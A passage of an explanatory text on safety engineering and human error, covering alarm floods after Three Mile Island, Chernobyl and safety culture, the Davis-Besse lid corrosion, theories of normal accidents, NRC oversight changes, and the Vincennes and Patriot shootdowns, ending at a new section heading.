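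The NRC ordered every station to review its control room, including the alarm panels, for features that made mistakes likely. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag had covered one of the two lights for the closed feedwater valves. Stations also had to install a safety parameter display, a single screen showing the few measurements that matter most in an emergency. The NRC let companies negotiate their schedules for many of these changes, but its *Task I.D* singled out this display as one that should not wait.

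In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to pass on lessons like the one from Davis-Besse. INPO also helped with the control room reviews. According to NUTAC's *Human Engineering Principles for Control Room Design Review*, an INPO review group saw the need for a joint committee of power companies on these reviews, and INPO's management approved the committee's charter. Companies could then learn from one another's reviews. The industry made so many changes in the same few years that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to safety.

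### How operators manage alarms now

The chemical and energy industries have since developed standards for keeping alarms to a number that people can handle. The American standard is ISA-18.2. The British-based engineering association EEMUA publishes a widely used guide. Their usual benchmarks for one operator are:

| Situation | Number of alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 1 in 10 minutes | Acceptable |
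| Normal running | 2 in 10 minutes | About the most an operator can manage |
| Any time | More than 10 in 10 minutes | An alarm flood |
| After a major fault | More than 100 in 10 minutes | Excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarms |

The last line is close to what Faust described. These figures come largely from industrial experience, and one alarm that needs a difficult decision can take more work than ten that need a button press, so the figures are best treated as signs that a system needs attention.

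The simplest improvement is to remove alarms. Engineers ask what the operator should do about each alarm, remove those that require no action, and rank the rest. ISA-18.2 suggests giving only about 5% of alarms the highest priority, because operators can't use priority to decide what to handle first if every alarm has the same one.

Other methods stop one fault from producing repeated alarms. A measurement that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms, gives the standard remedy, called hysteresis or a dead band. If L is the limit and h the width of the band, a high alarm follows these rules:

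alarm starts when measurement ≥ L; alarm clears when measurement < L − h

With a limit of 100 and a band of 5, a reading that fluctuates between 98 and 101 causes only one alarm. A short delay before the alarm sounds also reduces alarms from brief spikes, but it postpones real warnings.

Sending each alarm to the right person at the right time reduces the load further. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes how an American physics laboratory does this for a detector full of liquid argon. Critical alarms go to a coordinator's phone at any hour, while others wait until the working day begins.

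Suppression is more dangerous because an alarm can stay hidden after the reason for hiding it has gone. Software can hide alarms that are expected in the plant's current state, such as low flow from a pump that an operator has deliberately stopped. Operators can also temporarily "shelve" an alarm by hand. In interviews for the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), staff at a particle accelerator said they had to remember which alarms they had bypassed, and some kept personal lists. One operator forgot a bypassed alarm until something else in the system looked wrong. A time limit on each bypass would guard against this.

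Suppressing alarms during an alarm flood involves the same trade-off as setting a detection threshold. At Three Mile Island, a filter that hid alarms that are normal after a turbine shutdown would have helped greatly, provided it still showed the high drain pipe temperature, which the crew mistook for normal.

### Software that diagnoses faults

Researchers are now testing software that diagnoses faults as well as software that filters alarms. *AutoGraph* (2025) connects a fault-diagnosis program for nuclear power stations to software that finds and carries out the matching procedure. The diagnosis program, a neural network that analyses sequences of sensor measurements, identified the initial fault correctly in 100% of its tests. A perfect score doesn't rule out errors, because a program that made none in 300 independent tests could still have a true error rate of about 1%.

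Identifying the initial fault would also have helped little at Three Mile Island. The crew knew within seconds that the turbine and reactor had shut down. They missed the second fault, a valve that stuck 13 seconds later. A program that chose a procedure based only on the first fault could have missed it too.

In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers gave a language model 31 simultaneous measurements from a test rig that imitates a small reactor. The rig was producing no power even though its electrical instruments showed a voltage and a current. The model correctly attributed this to fully inserted control rods rather than broken equipment. It also flagged physically impossible readings, such as negative flow rates. The 1979 crew needed a similar skill to notice that two gauges could not both mean what they seemed to mean. The researchers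 concluded that such a model can improve operators' decisions, but correctly explaining one state of a rig is weak evidence of how a crew would perform with the model's help during an emergency.

*OperAItor* gives language models more responsibility by letting them run a simulated chemical plant. It requires them to deal with the plant's underlying condition rather than treat each alarm as a separate problem. Operators at Three Mile Island made the mistake of treating the pressuriser level as a separate problem, controlling it while the reactor ran short of water.

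Training data may be the hardest problem. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that developers must rely heavily on simulators, and a program trained on B&W's simulator in 1978 would have learned the same wrong lesson as the operators. Exams can have the same weakness. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests language models on the questions human operators must answer to get a licence. A high score shows that a model gives the answers examiners expect, but in 1978 a candidate who kept the injection pumps running as the pressuriser filled could have failed B&W's exam.

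A much simpler program could have detected the danger at Three Mile Island. It needed only to compare the water's temperature with its boiling point at the current pressure and sound one alarm when the two met. That alarm would have given the crew a clear warning five and a half minutes after the pumps stopped, more than two hours before the core was uncovered.

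## Chernobyl, Davis-Besse and the idea of a safety culture

American power companies changed their control rooms and training after Three Mile Island, but the Soviet Union did not act on the same lessons. On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* reports that the explosion killed two workers and that 28 people died of radiation sickness within weeks. Estimates of later deaths vary widely. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments predicted that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people.

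In September 1986, INSAG, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report on the Chernobyl accident. Over the next six years, the group greatly changed its view of who was to blame, but it kept the term and widened its meaning.

### A reactor that sped up as its water boiled

Neutrons keep a reactor running by splitting atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods reduce the power by absorbing neutrons. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, the cooling water absorbed neutrons too. It absorbed fewer when it turned to steam, so under some conditions boiling raised the power, which boiled more water and raised the power further.

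The control rods had a dangerous flaw. Each had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could begin by increasing the power there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

The staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power fell to 30 megawatts and they could raise it only to about 200. They withdrew almost all the control rods to keep the reactor going. During the test, the water flow fell and steam increased. Then an operator started an emergency shutdown, and within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), INSAG's second report, judged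 that the descending rods were probably a decisive factor but accepted that nobody may ever know for certain.

The operators had no convenient way to see the danger. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to remain in the core, but the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The operators also thought the limit was meant to help them spread the power evenly, and nobody had taught them that having too few rods in the core made the reactor unstable.

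### How the blame moved

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts told the IAEA that operators had caused the accident through an unlikely series of rule violations. They did not mention the flaw in the rods. INSAG found their account plausible and repeated it in the report that the IAEA's *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986) presented to member states. After reading two further Soviet investigations, INSAG had withdrawn or revised several of the accusations against the operators by 1992.

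| What INSAG believed in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Operators broke a ban on running below 700 megawatts | There was no such ban, though there should have been |
| They broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Normal procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
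| An operator's error made the power collapse to 30 megawatts | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have failed |
| They left too few rods in the core | They did, but they probably did not know the number or understand why it mattered |

INSAG still thought the operators had acted badly by changing the test on the spot, instead of stopping to think, when they could not reach the planned power. But it now put more weight on the reactor's design and the organisations behind it. In 1983, staff at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania had discovered that inserting the rods could raise the power. The chief designer told other stations and promised changes, but nobody made them, apparently because engineers thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had also shown weaknesses in the design, and Chernobyl's operators never learned what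 had caused it.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought the revision did not go far enough. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995), he disputed the group's account of the physics, including its claim that a high flow of water had made boiling begin at the bottom of the core. A Soviet court had sent him to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a strong interest in blaming the design. However, INSAG's own revisions support his wider complaint that the early reports were unfair to the operators.

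### What INSAG asked of managers and workers

By 1991 many people were using the term "safety culture" without agreeing on its meaning. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make it an overriding priority to give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers both attitudes and structures because a worker can follow a good procedure without thinking about it.

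INSAG asked managers to define who was responsible for what, train people to understand the consequences of mistakes, and invite outsiders to check their work. It also said bonuses should not depend on electricity output alone. Managers could punish gross negligence or repeated failings, but not so harshly that workers began hiding their errors.

INSAG asked individuals to have a questioning attitude, work carefully and communicate. Before starting a task, a worker should ask what could go wrong and whether anything was unusual, and should stop and think if something unexpected happened. This questioning attitude can conflict with following procedures, which INSAG also wanted people to do. The operators at Three Mile Island had followed their training, which was wrong.

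INSAG expected organisations to reply, "But this is what we do already," so it added a long list of questions for them to ask themselves. It also suggested things to measure, such as the number of overdue repairs and the time safety equipment spent out of service.

The NRC adopted its own definition twenty years later. In the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), a safety culture consists of the values and behaviour that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves to putting safety above competing goals. The NRC lists nine traits:

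| Trait | What it means |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do |
| Problem identification and resolution | People find, assess and correct problems promptly |
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes responsibility for safety |
| Work processes | People plan and control work so that it stays safe |
| Continuous learning | People look for ways to improve safety and use them |
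| Environment for raising concerns | Staff can report a concern without fear of retaliation |
| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety |
| Respectful work environment | People trust and respect one another |
| Questioning attitude | People avoid complacency and look for signs of error |

The NRC added the questioning attitude late, after a study by the industry's own institute, INPO, found strong support for it among power station staff. The statement is not a regulation, and the NRC cannot enforce it. It was still listed in the NRC's *Commission Policy Statements*, last updated in August 2026.

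### The hole in the reactor lid

Davis-Besse, the Ohio station where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, had another near miss in March 2002. Workers repairing its reactor found that acid had eaten a cavity about 17 cm long and 10 to 13 cm wide through the steel lid, which was about 17 cm thick. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole.

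Water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. The water had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles, the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid. No instrument measured the thickness of the lid, and the total leakage stayed below the legal limit of one US gallon (3.8 litres) a minute, so no alarm failed. The evidence was in dirty filters, stains and maintenance records, which the NRC's lessons-learned task force and other investigators later pieced together.

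| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| From 1990 | Engineers propose cutting openings that would make the lid easier to inspect and clean | Managers repeatedly postpone the work |
| 1999 | Boric acid and rust clog the filters of the monitors that check the air for radioactivity | Staff change filters every day or two instead of about once a month, and bring in equipment to clean the air |
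| April 2000 | Workers photograph rust-coloured deposits that have flowed out from the top of the lid | Staff remove some of the deposits and restart the reactor |
| August 2001 | After other stations find cracked nozzles, the NRC asks those most at risk to inspect theirs by 31 December | The owner, FirstEnergy, asks to wait until it refuels the reactor in the spring |
| November 2001 | NRC staff draft an order to shut the reactor down | The NRC agrees to let it run until 16 February 2002 |

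Joints above the lid had leaked before, so staff assumed that the boric acid came from there. They also believed that acid landing on a hot lid would dry out and do little harm. Neither belief explained the rust in the filters, which had to come from corroding steel.

The delay of about six weeks probably made little difference to a cavity that had been growing for years, but it is evidence of the company's and the regulator's priorities. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed that conclusion. The NRC later estimated that the cavity had raised the chance of core damage to about 6 in 1,000 over a year, which made the incident one of the most serious near misses at an American reactor since 1979.

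The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) blames severe safety problems at Davis-Besse and at the Millstone station in Connecticut on managers ignoring workers' concerns or retaliating against those who raised them. This fits the traits on the NRC's list, but it does not explain why people who saw the deposits stopped finding them alarming.

### How a deviation becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals that hot gas was never supposed to reach. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They studied the damage, decided the seal had enough safety margin, and approved the next launch. Later flights caused more damage, and each time the engineers widened the range they considered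 acceptable.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules for accepting a risk. Each new case was only slightly worse than the last one they had accepted, so no single decision had to be reckless.

Small steps like these compound quickly. Suppose staff compare the deposits on a reactor lid with those found at the previous inspection and accept up to 20% more. After ten inspections, they could be accepting about six times the original amount (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). They would notice the change much sooner if they compared each inspection with the original clean lid. At Davis-Besse, staff had come to treat replacing the monitors' filters every other day as routine maintenance, which kept the monitors working while the cause of the clogging grew worse.

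Honest drift explains only part of what happened at Davis-Besse. Juries convicted two former employees of concealing information from the NRC, and FirstEnergy paid $28 million to settle a criminal case. But the drift began before the NRC asked about the nozzles, and it would have been dangerous even if everyone had told the truth.

### Near misses as false reassurance

Experiments suggest that people accept such deviations partly because they treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than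 the one whose mission failed.

In another of their experiments, participants guided an imaginary Mars rover and chose whether to drive it through bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather before were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same information about the probability of damage.

How a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin described earlier hurricanes to participants. People were less inclined to protect themselves when told only that a house had survived, but descriptions that drew attention to how easily the harm could have happened removed or reversed this effect. The choices were hypothetical and little was at stake, but the result supports describing a near miss by what nearly happened.

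A calculation shows how much information people lose when they count a near miss as a success. Suppose a station is equally likely to be in a sound condition or a dangerous one:

| What happens in a year | Chance if sound | Chance if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| An accident | 0.1% | 10% |
| A near miss | 2% | 40% |
| Neither | 97.9% | 50% |

A manager who notes only that the year passed without an accident should lower their estimate of the chance that the station is dangerous from 50% to about 47%. But if the manager also records a near miss that year, which is 20 times as likely at a dangerous station as at a safe one, the estimate should rise to about 95%.

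### Whether good organisation is enough

INSAG and the NRC assumed that better organisation could prevent disasters. After studying Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies it could not. He claimed that a system will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it, if it is both complex in its interactions and tightly coupled. In a system with complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that nobody has foreseen and operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for people to step in.

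Perrow also thought that such systems need contradictory kinds of management. Operators must be able to improvise when unforeseen faults occur, but tight coupling requires strict central control. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their possible disasters outweighed their benefits.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some dangerous organisations had so few accidents. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. On a carrier, they found, rank was normally strict, but during busy flight operations people deferred to whoever knew the most about the problem, and even junior sailors could halt a landing if they saw a hazard. Crews trained constantly, and several people checked each important step. These "high-reliability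 organisations" seemed to combine central control with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible.

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety*. He chose these forces because they seemed to favour the high-reliability school. They had leaders who took safety very seriously, as well as plenty of money and backup equipment, and they had never had an accidental nuclear war or even an accidental nuclear explosion. If Perrow's theory was right, the archives should still contain many dangerous incidents.

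On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field, an airbase in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Sagan also found that commands often explained incidents in ways that protected their reputations, which made the incidents harder to learn from.

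Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. It had described how some organisations stayed reliable and what this required of them. On that reading, the two theories disagree less than Sagan suggested. But La Porte's group also conceded part of the argument, since Perrow had never denied that good management makes accidents rarer.

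The same incidents can support either side. An admirer of the military could count Volk Field as a success because an officer caught the error. Sagan could reply that only one officer on a runway kept armed aircraft from taking off because of a bear. The number of remaining safeguards is better evidence than the outcome, and at Volk Field few remained. But those aircraft were still many steps away from starting a nuclear war.

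Other critics doubt that Perrow's theory fits the accident that inspired it. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explained the accident, including the failure to pass on warnings. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse supports his argument. The corroded lid fits the theory even less well, because the corrosion took years, followed a simple path and gave people many chances to stop it. Chernobyl fits better because the reactor's faults combined in a way the operators did not understand and destroyed it within seconds, although engineers had known about the faulty rods for three years.

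Comparisons with aircraft carriers also have limits. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out that some of the Berkeley group's examples had more slack than the systems Perrow's theory describes. A carrier can send an approaching aircraft round again, but reactor operators have no comparable way to gain time during a power surge.

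### When safeguards add risk

Sagan's most practical argument was that extra safeguards can themselves cause accidents. In the 1960s a bomber carrying nuclear weapons regularly circled near the warning radar at Thule. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked the base or its communications had merely failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, or if one of the bombs had exploded, the safeguard could have produced the same sign of an attack that it was meant to help officers interpret. NORAD's blank attack warnings, sent to reveal faults in its communication lines, produced false signs of an attack when a chip failed in 1980.

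Sagan later added two human reasons in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). People may check less carefully when they know others will check too, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel well protected.

Simple arithmetic shows how more protection can become worse. Let a be the chance that a dangerous fault arises in a year, m the chance that each safeguard misses it, s the chance that each safeguard causes a disaster itself, and n the number of safeguards. When the added risks are small, the total is roughly:

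risk = a × mⁿ + n × s

Suppose a is 10%, m is 10% and s is 0.1%.

| Safeguards | Every safeguard misses the fault | A safeguard causes a disaster | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.401% |

The second safeguard helps greatly, but the third and fourth do slightly more harm than good. The formula assumes that safeguards fail independently, and a common-cause failure would make the extra ones even less useful. But if s were a thousand times smaller, the third and fourth would both be worth having. An engineer therefore has to estimate how a safeguard could cause harm as well as how often it would work.

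### Measuring safety culture before an accident

Regulators want to recognise a weak safety culture before it leads to a disaster, and surveys are the obvious method. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) reported the largest American test of this method in *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, using answers from 2,876 workers at 63 nuclear power stations. Stations with better survey results tended to perform better on several measures at the time, though the correlations were modest. There was weaker evidence that the surveys predicted later performance.

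Even 63 stations is a small sample for testing whether survey scores are correlated with safety problems. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and with 63 stations, one between about −0.25 and 0.25 could easily arise by chance. If the true correlation were −0.3, the scores would account for only 9% of the variation in safety problems between stations.

Reviews of studies in other industries give similar results, with correlations between accidents and workers' views of safety ranging from about −0.2 (Clarke, 2006) to about −0.4 for whole work groups (Christian et al., 2009). Most of these accidents were injuries such as falls and cuts, which may have little to do with corrosion in a reactor lid. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) also found that past injuries predicted survey answers better than the answers predicted later injuries, so some of the correlation exists because accidents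 change people's opinions.

Critics object that "safety culture" explains failures only after they have happened. For example, INSAG accepted that disconnecting Chernobyl's emergency cooling was authorised and did not affect the accident, but still cited the long disconnection as a sign of a poor safety culture. Few people would have heard about the disconnection if there had been no explosion. Before 2002 the NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, and Congress's auditors found that this reputation had led inspectors to ask fewer questions. The objection is strongest when investigators choose the evidence after an accident, and much weaker if someone records a measure in advance and then counts how often it was right.

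The NRC has done this with inspection findings instead of surveys. Its inspectors assign many findings a cause, such as poor decision-making or a reluctance to raise concerns. If enough findings at one station share a cause within a year, the station has a "theme". According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), stations with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of the best performance category within a year. A theme is therefore a useful warning sign, but far from a reliable one. If 5% of other stations dropped out in a year and 10% of stations with a theme did, nine out of ten stations with a theme would still have stayed in the best category.

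The programme also flags few stations. From 2015 it required six findings with the same specific cause instead of four. Stations reached a threshold only 18 times over the next decade, when they would have done so 89 times under the old rule. In 2023 an NRC review found that the programme had not fully met its objectives, and a later version of the review recommended adding periodic assessments of safety culture.

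In January 2026 the NRC's commissioners agreed to simplify the programme by replacing 23 specific causes with three broad areas: human performance, finding and fixing problems, and freedom to raise concerns (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). They also told staff to reconsider the thresholds. Broad areas may reveal a pattern that narrow categories would split up, but they give a station less guidance on what to correct. In July 2026 the NRC's list of inspection manuals still included the 2019 chapter on specific causes.

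Larger cuts followed. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC will send a team of two every three years, instead of a team of four every two years, to examine how stations find and fix problems. NRC staff had proposed ending the team visits and moving their work into smaller annual checks, although inspections of this subject had produced more findings than any other kind. The visits will now cover only stations' programmes for correcting problems and will no longer look at whether workers feel free to raise concerns.

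In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff justified an overall 38% cut in direct inspection hours by citing 25 years of improvement. Events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns by about half. *Commissioner Marzano’s comments on SECY-25-0045* supported the simpler categories but warned against complacency, and said extensive changes were acceptable only if the NRC could still detect declining performance.

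The improvement is real, but it is weak evidence that much less inspection would be enough, because it came while inspection hours were nearly constant. The NRC's programme called for about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and 2,012 before the cuts.

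## Two opposite errors in air defence: the USS Vincennes and the Patriot missile

Air defence crews protect ships and troops from aircraft and missiles. They judge warnings much as officers at NORAD did, but often have a minute or less to decide whether to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing about 290 people. Its crew had reported a diving fighter while its computers showed a climbing aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews had relied on computers that were wrong.

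### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Stark. Captains then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Like lowering a detection threshold, this made misses less likely and false alarms more likely.

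The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its data on tape, and Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 a.m., 27 minutes late. Iranian fighters used the same airport, and the airliner's route led towards the Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off desks in the control room. Seven minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, the ship's missiles hit it.

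| | What the tapes showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A Mode III code, 6760, throughout | A Mode II code, 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet when the first missile left | A descent, to 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the air corridor, about three nautical miles from its centre | Leaving the corridor to attack |

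### How the airliner became a fighter

A transponder answers radio queries with a code, which helps others identify the aircraft. Both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. A crew member on the Vincennes sent a query while the airliner was near the airport, then left the equipment aimed at that spot for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground had probably sent the Mode II reply.

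A crew member announced that the aircraft was possibly an F-14, and another labelled it as an F-14 on the large screen. Someone checked the airline timetable but missed the flight's entry. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

The crew's altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was descending. The large screens could not show altitude, so checking his reports meant reading a number on a smaller display. The officer advising Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, had this display in front of him but passed on the reports without looking at it. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

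Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer might have read out the distance, which really was decreasing, instead of the altitude. Stress could have contributed to either mistake.

Several others also remembered a descent, but the shouting may have influenced them. One remembered 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it. The identification as an F-14 had also spread from one announcement, so the crew's agreement was little better evidence than NORAD's matching displays in 1979.

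The crew of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. He was better placed to judge, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle. Someone on the Vincennes also suggested that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody resolved the disagreement.

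### What Aegis identified

Kahn and colleagues are right that Aegis correctly measured the aircraft's climb after take-off, but wrong that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to recognise types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not even tell how large an aircraft was. A crew member had entered the aircraft's first label, "unknown, assumed enemy", by hand.

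The Mode III code was consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes flew along civilian routes. The crew's error was therefore to overlook accurate measurements that should have made them doubt their own identification of the aircraft, rather than to overrule a computer's identification of it as civilian.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, said the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe disagreed, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude.

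Whether the false report of a descent changed the outcome depends on how certain Rogers needed to be before firing. Suppose he would have put the chance of an attack at 50% before hearing the altitude, and that 80% of attackers but only 5% of airliners would be descending at that point, with the rest climbing. A report of a descent would then raise the chance of an attack to 94%, while a report of a climb would lower it to 17%. If 17% was enough for Rogers, he would have fired anyway, as Crowe thought he would. But if he needed to be more than half certain, the false report was decisive.

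The crew's errors also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had at first described a fast, diving aircraft outside the normal air corridor. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who failed to check the altitude, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn, and nobody was disciplined.

### How Patriot shot down a Tornado

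Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode (in the loop), but only supervise in automatic mode (on the loop). In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, a 1970s American missile defence designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among many more aircraft that it could mistake for missiles.

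In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The computer's criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, were so broad that the Tornado's descent matched them. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile in self-defence, killing both airmen. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

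A reply from the Tornado's transponder should have prevented the launch, but the battery received none. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

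The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could communicate with other units only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely alone, not that the computer had fired by itself. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, the crew might have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

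### How an order to get ready fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They kept Patriot's computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target without firing.

On 2 April this precaution failed. Radio interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

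The standby arrangement had put a human back in the loop, but the officer could not prepare to fire without also giving permission to fire. HI-EMA's software had a related weakness, since an officer could turn a drill into a public alert by choosing the wrong message. A separate step labelled "fire" would have prevented the loss of the F/A-18, unless the officer had also believed that the missile was real.

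An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Two losses in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

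Base rates explain how the Patriot could perform well and still be dangerous. It wrongly shot down an aircraft only about once in 20,500 sorties, yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory calls this rate unacceptable. If Iraq had fired only one missile and everything else had been the same, two of three engagements would have been mistakes.

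The type of target mattered too. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it illustrates why crews needed to know how reliable each kind of classification was, instead of trusting them all equally.

### Silence as evidence

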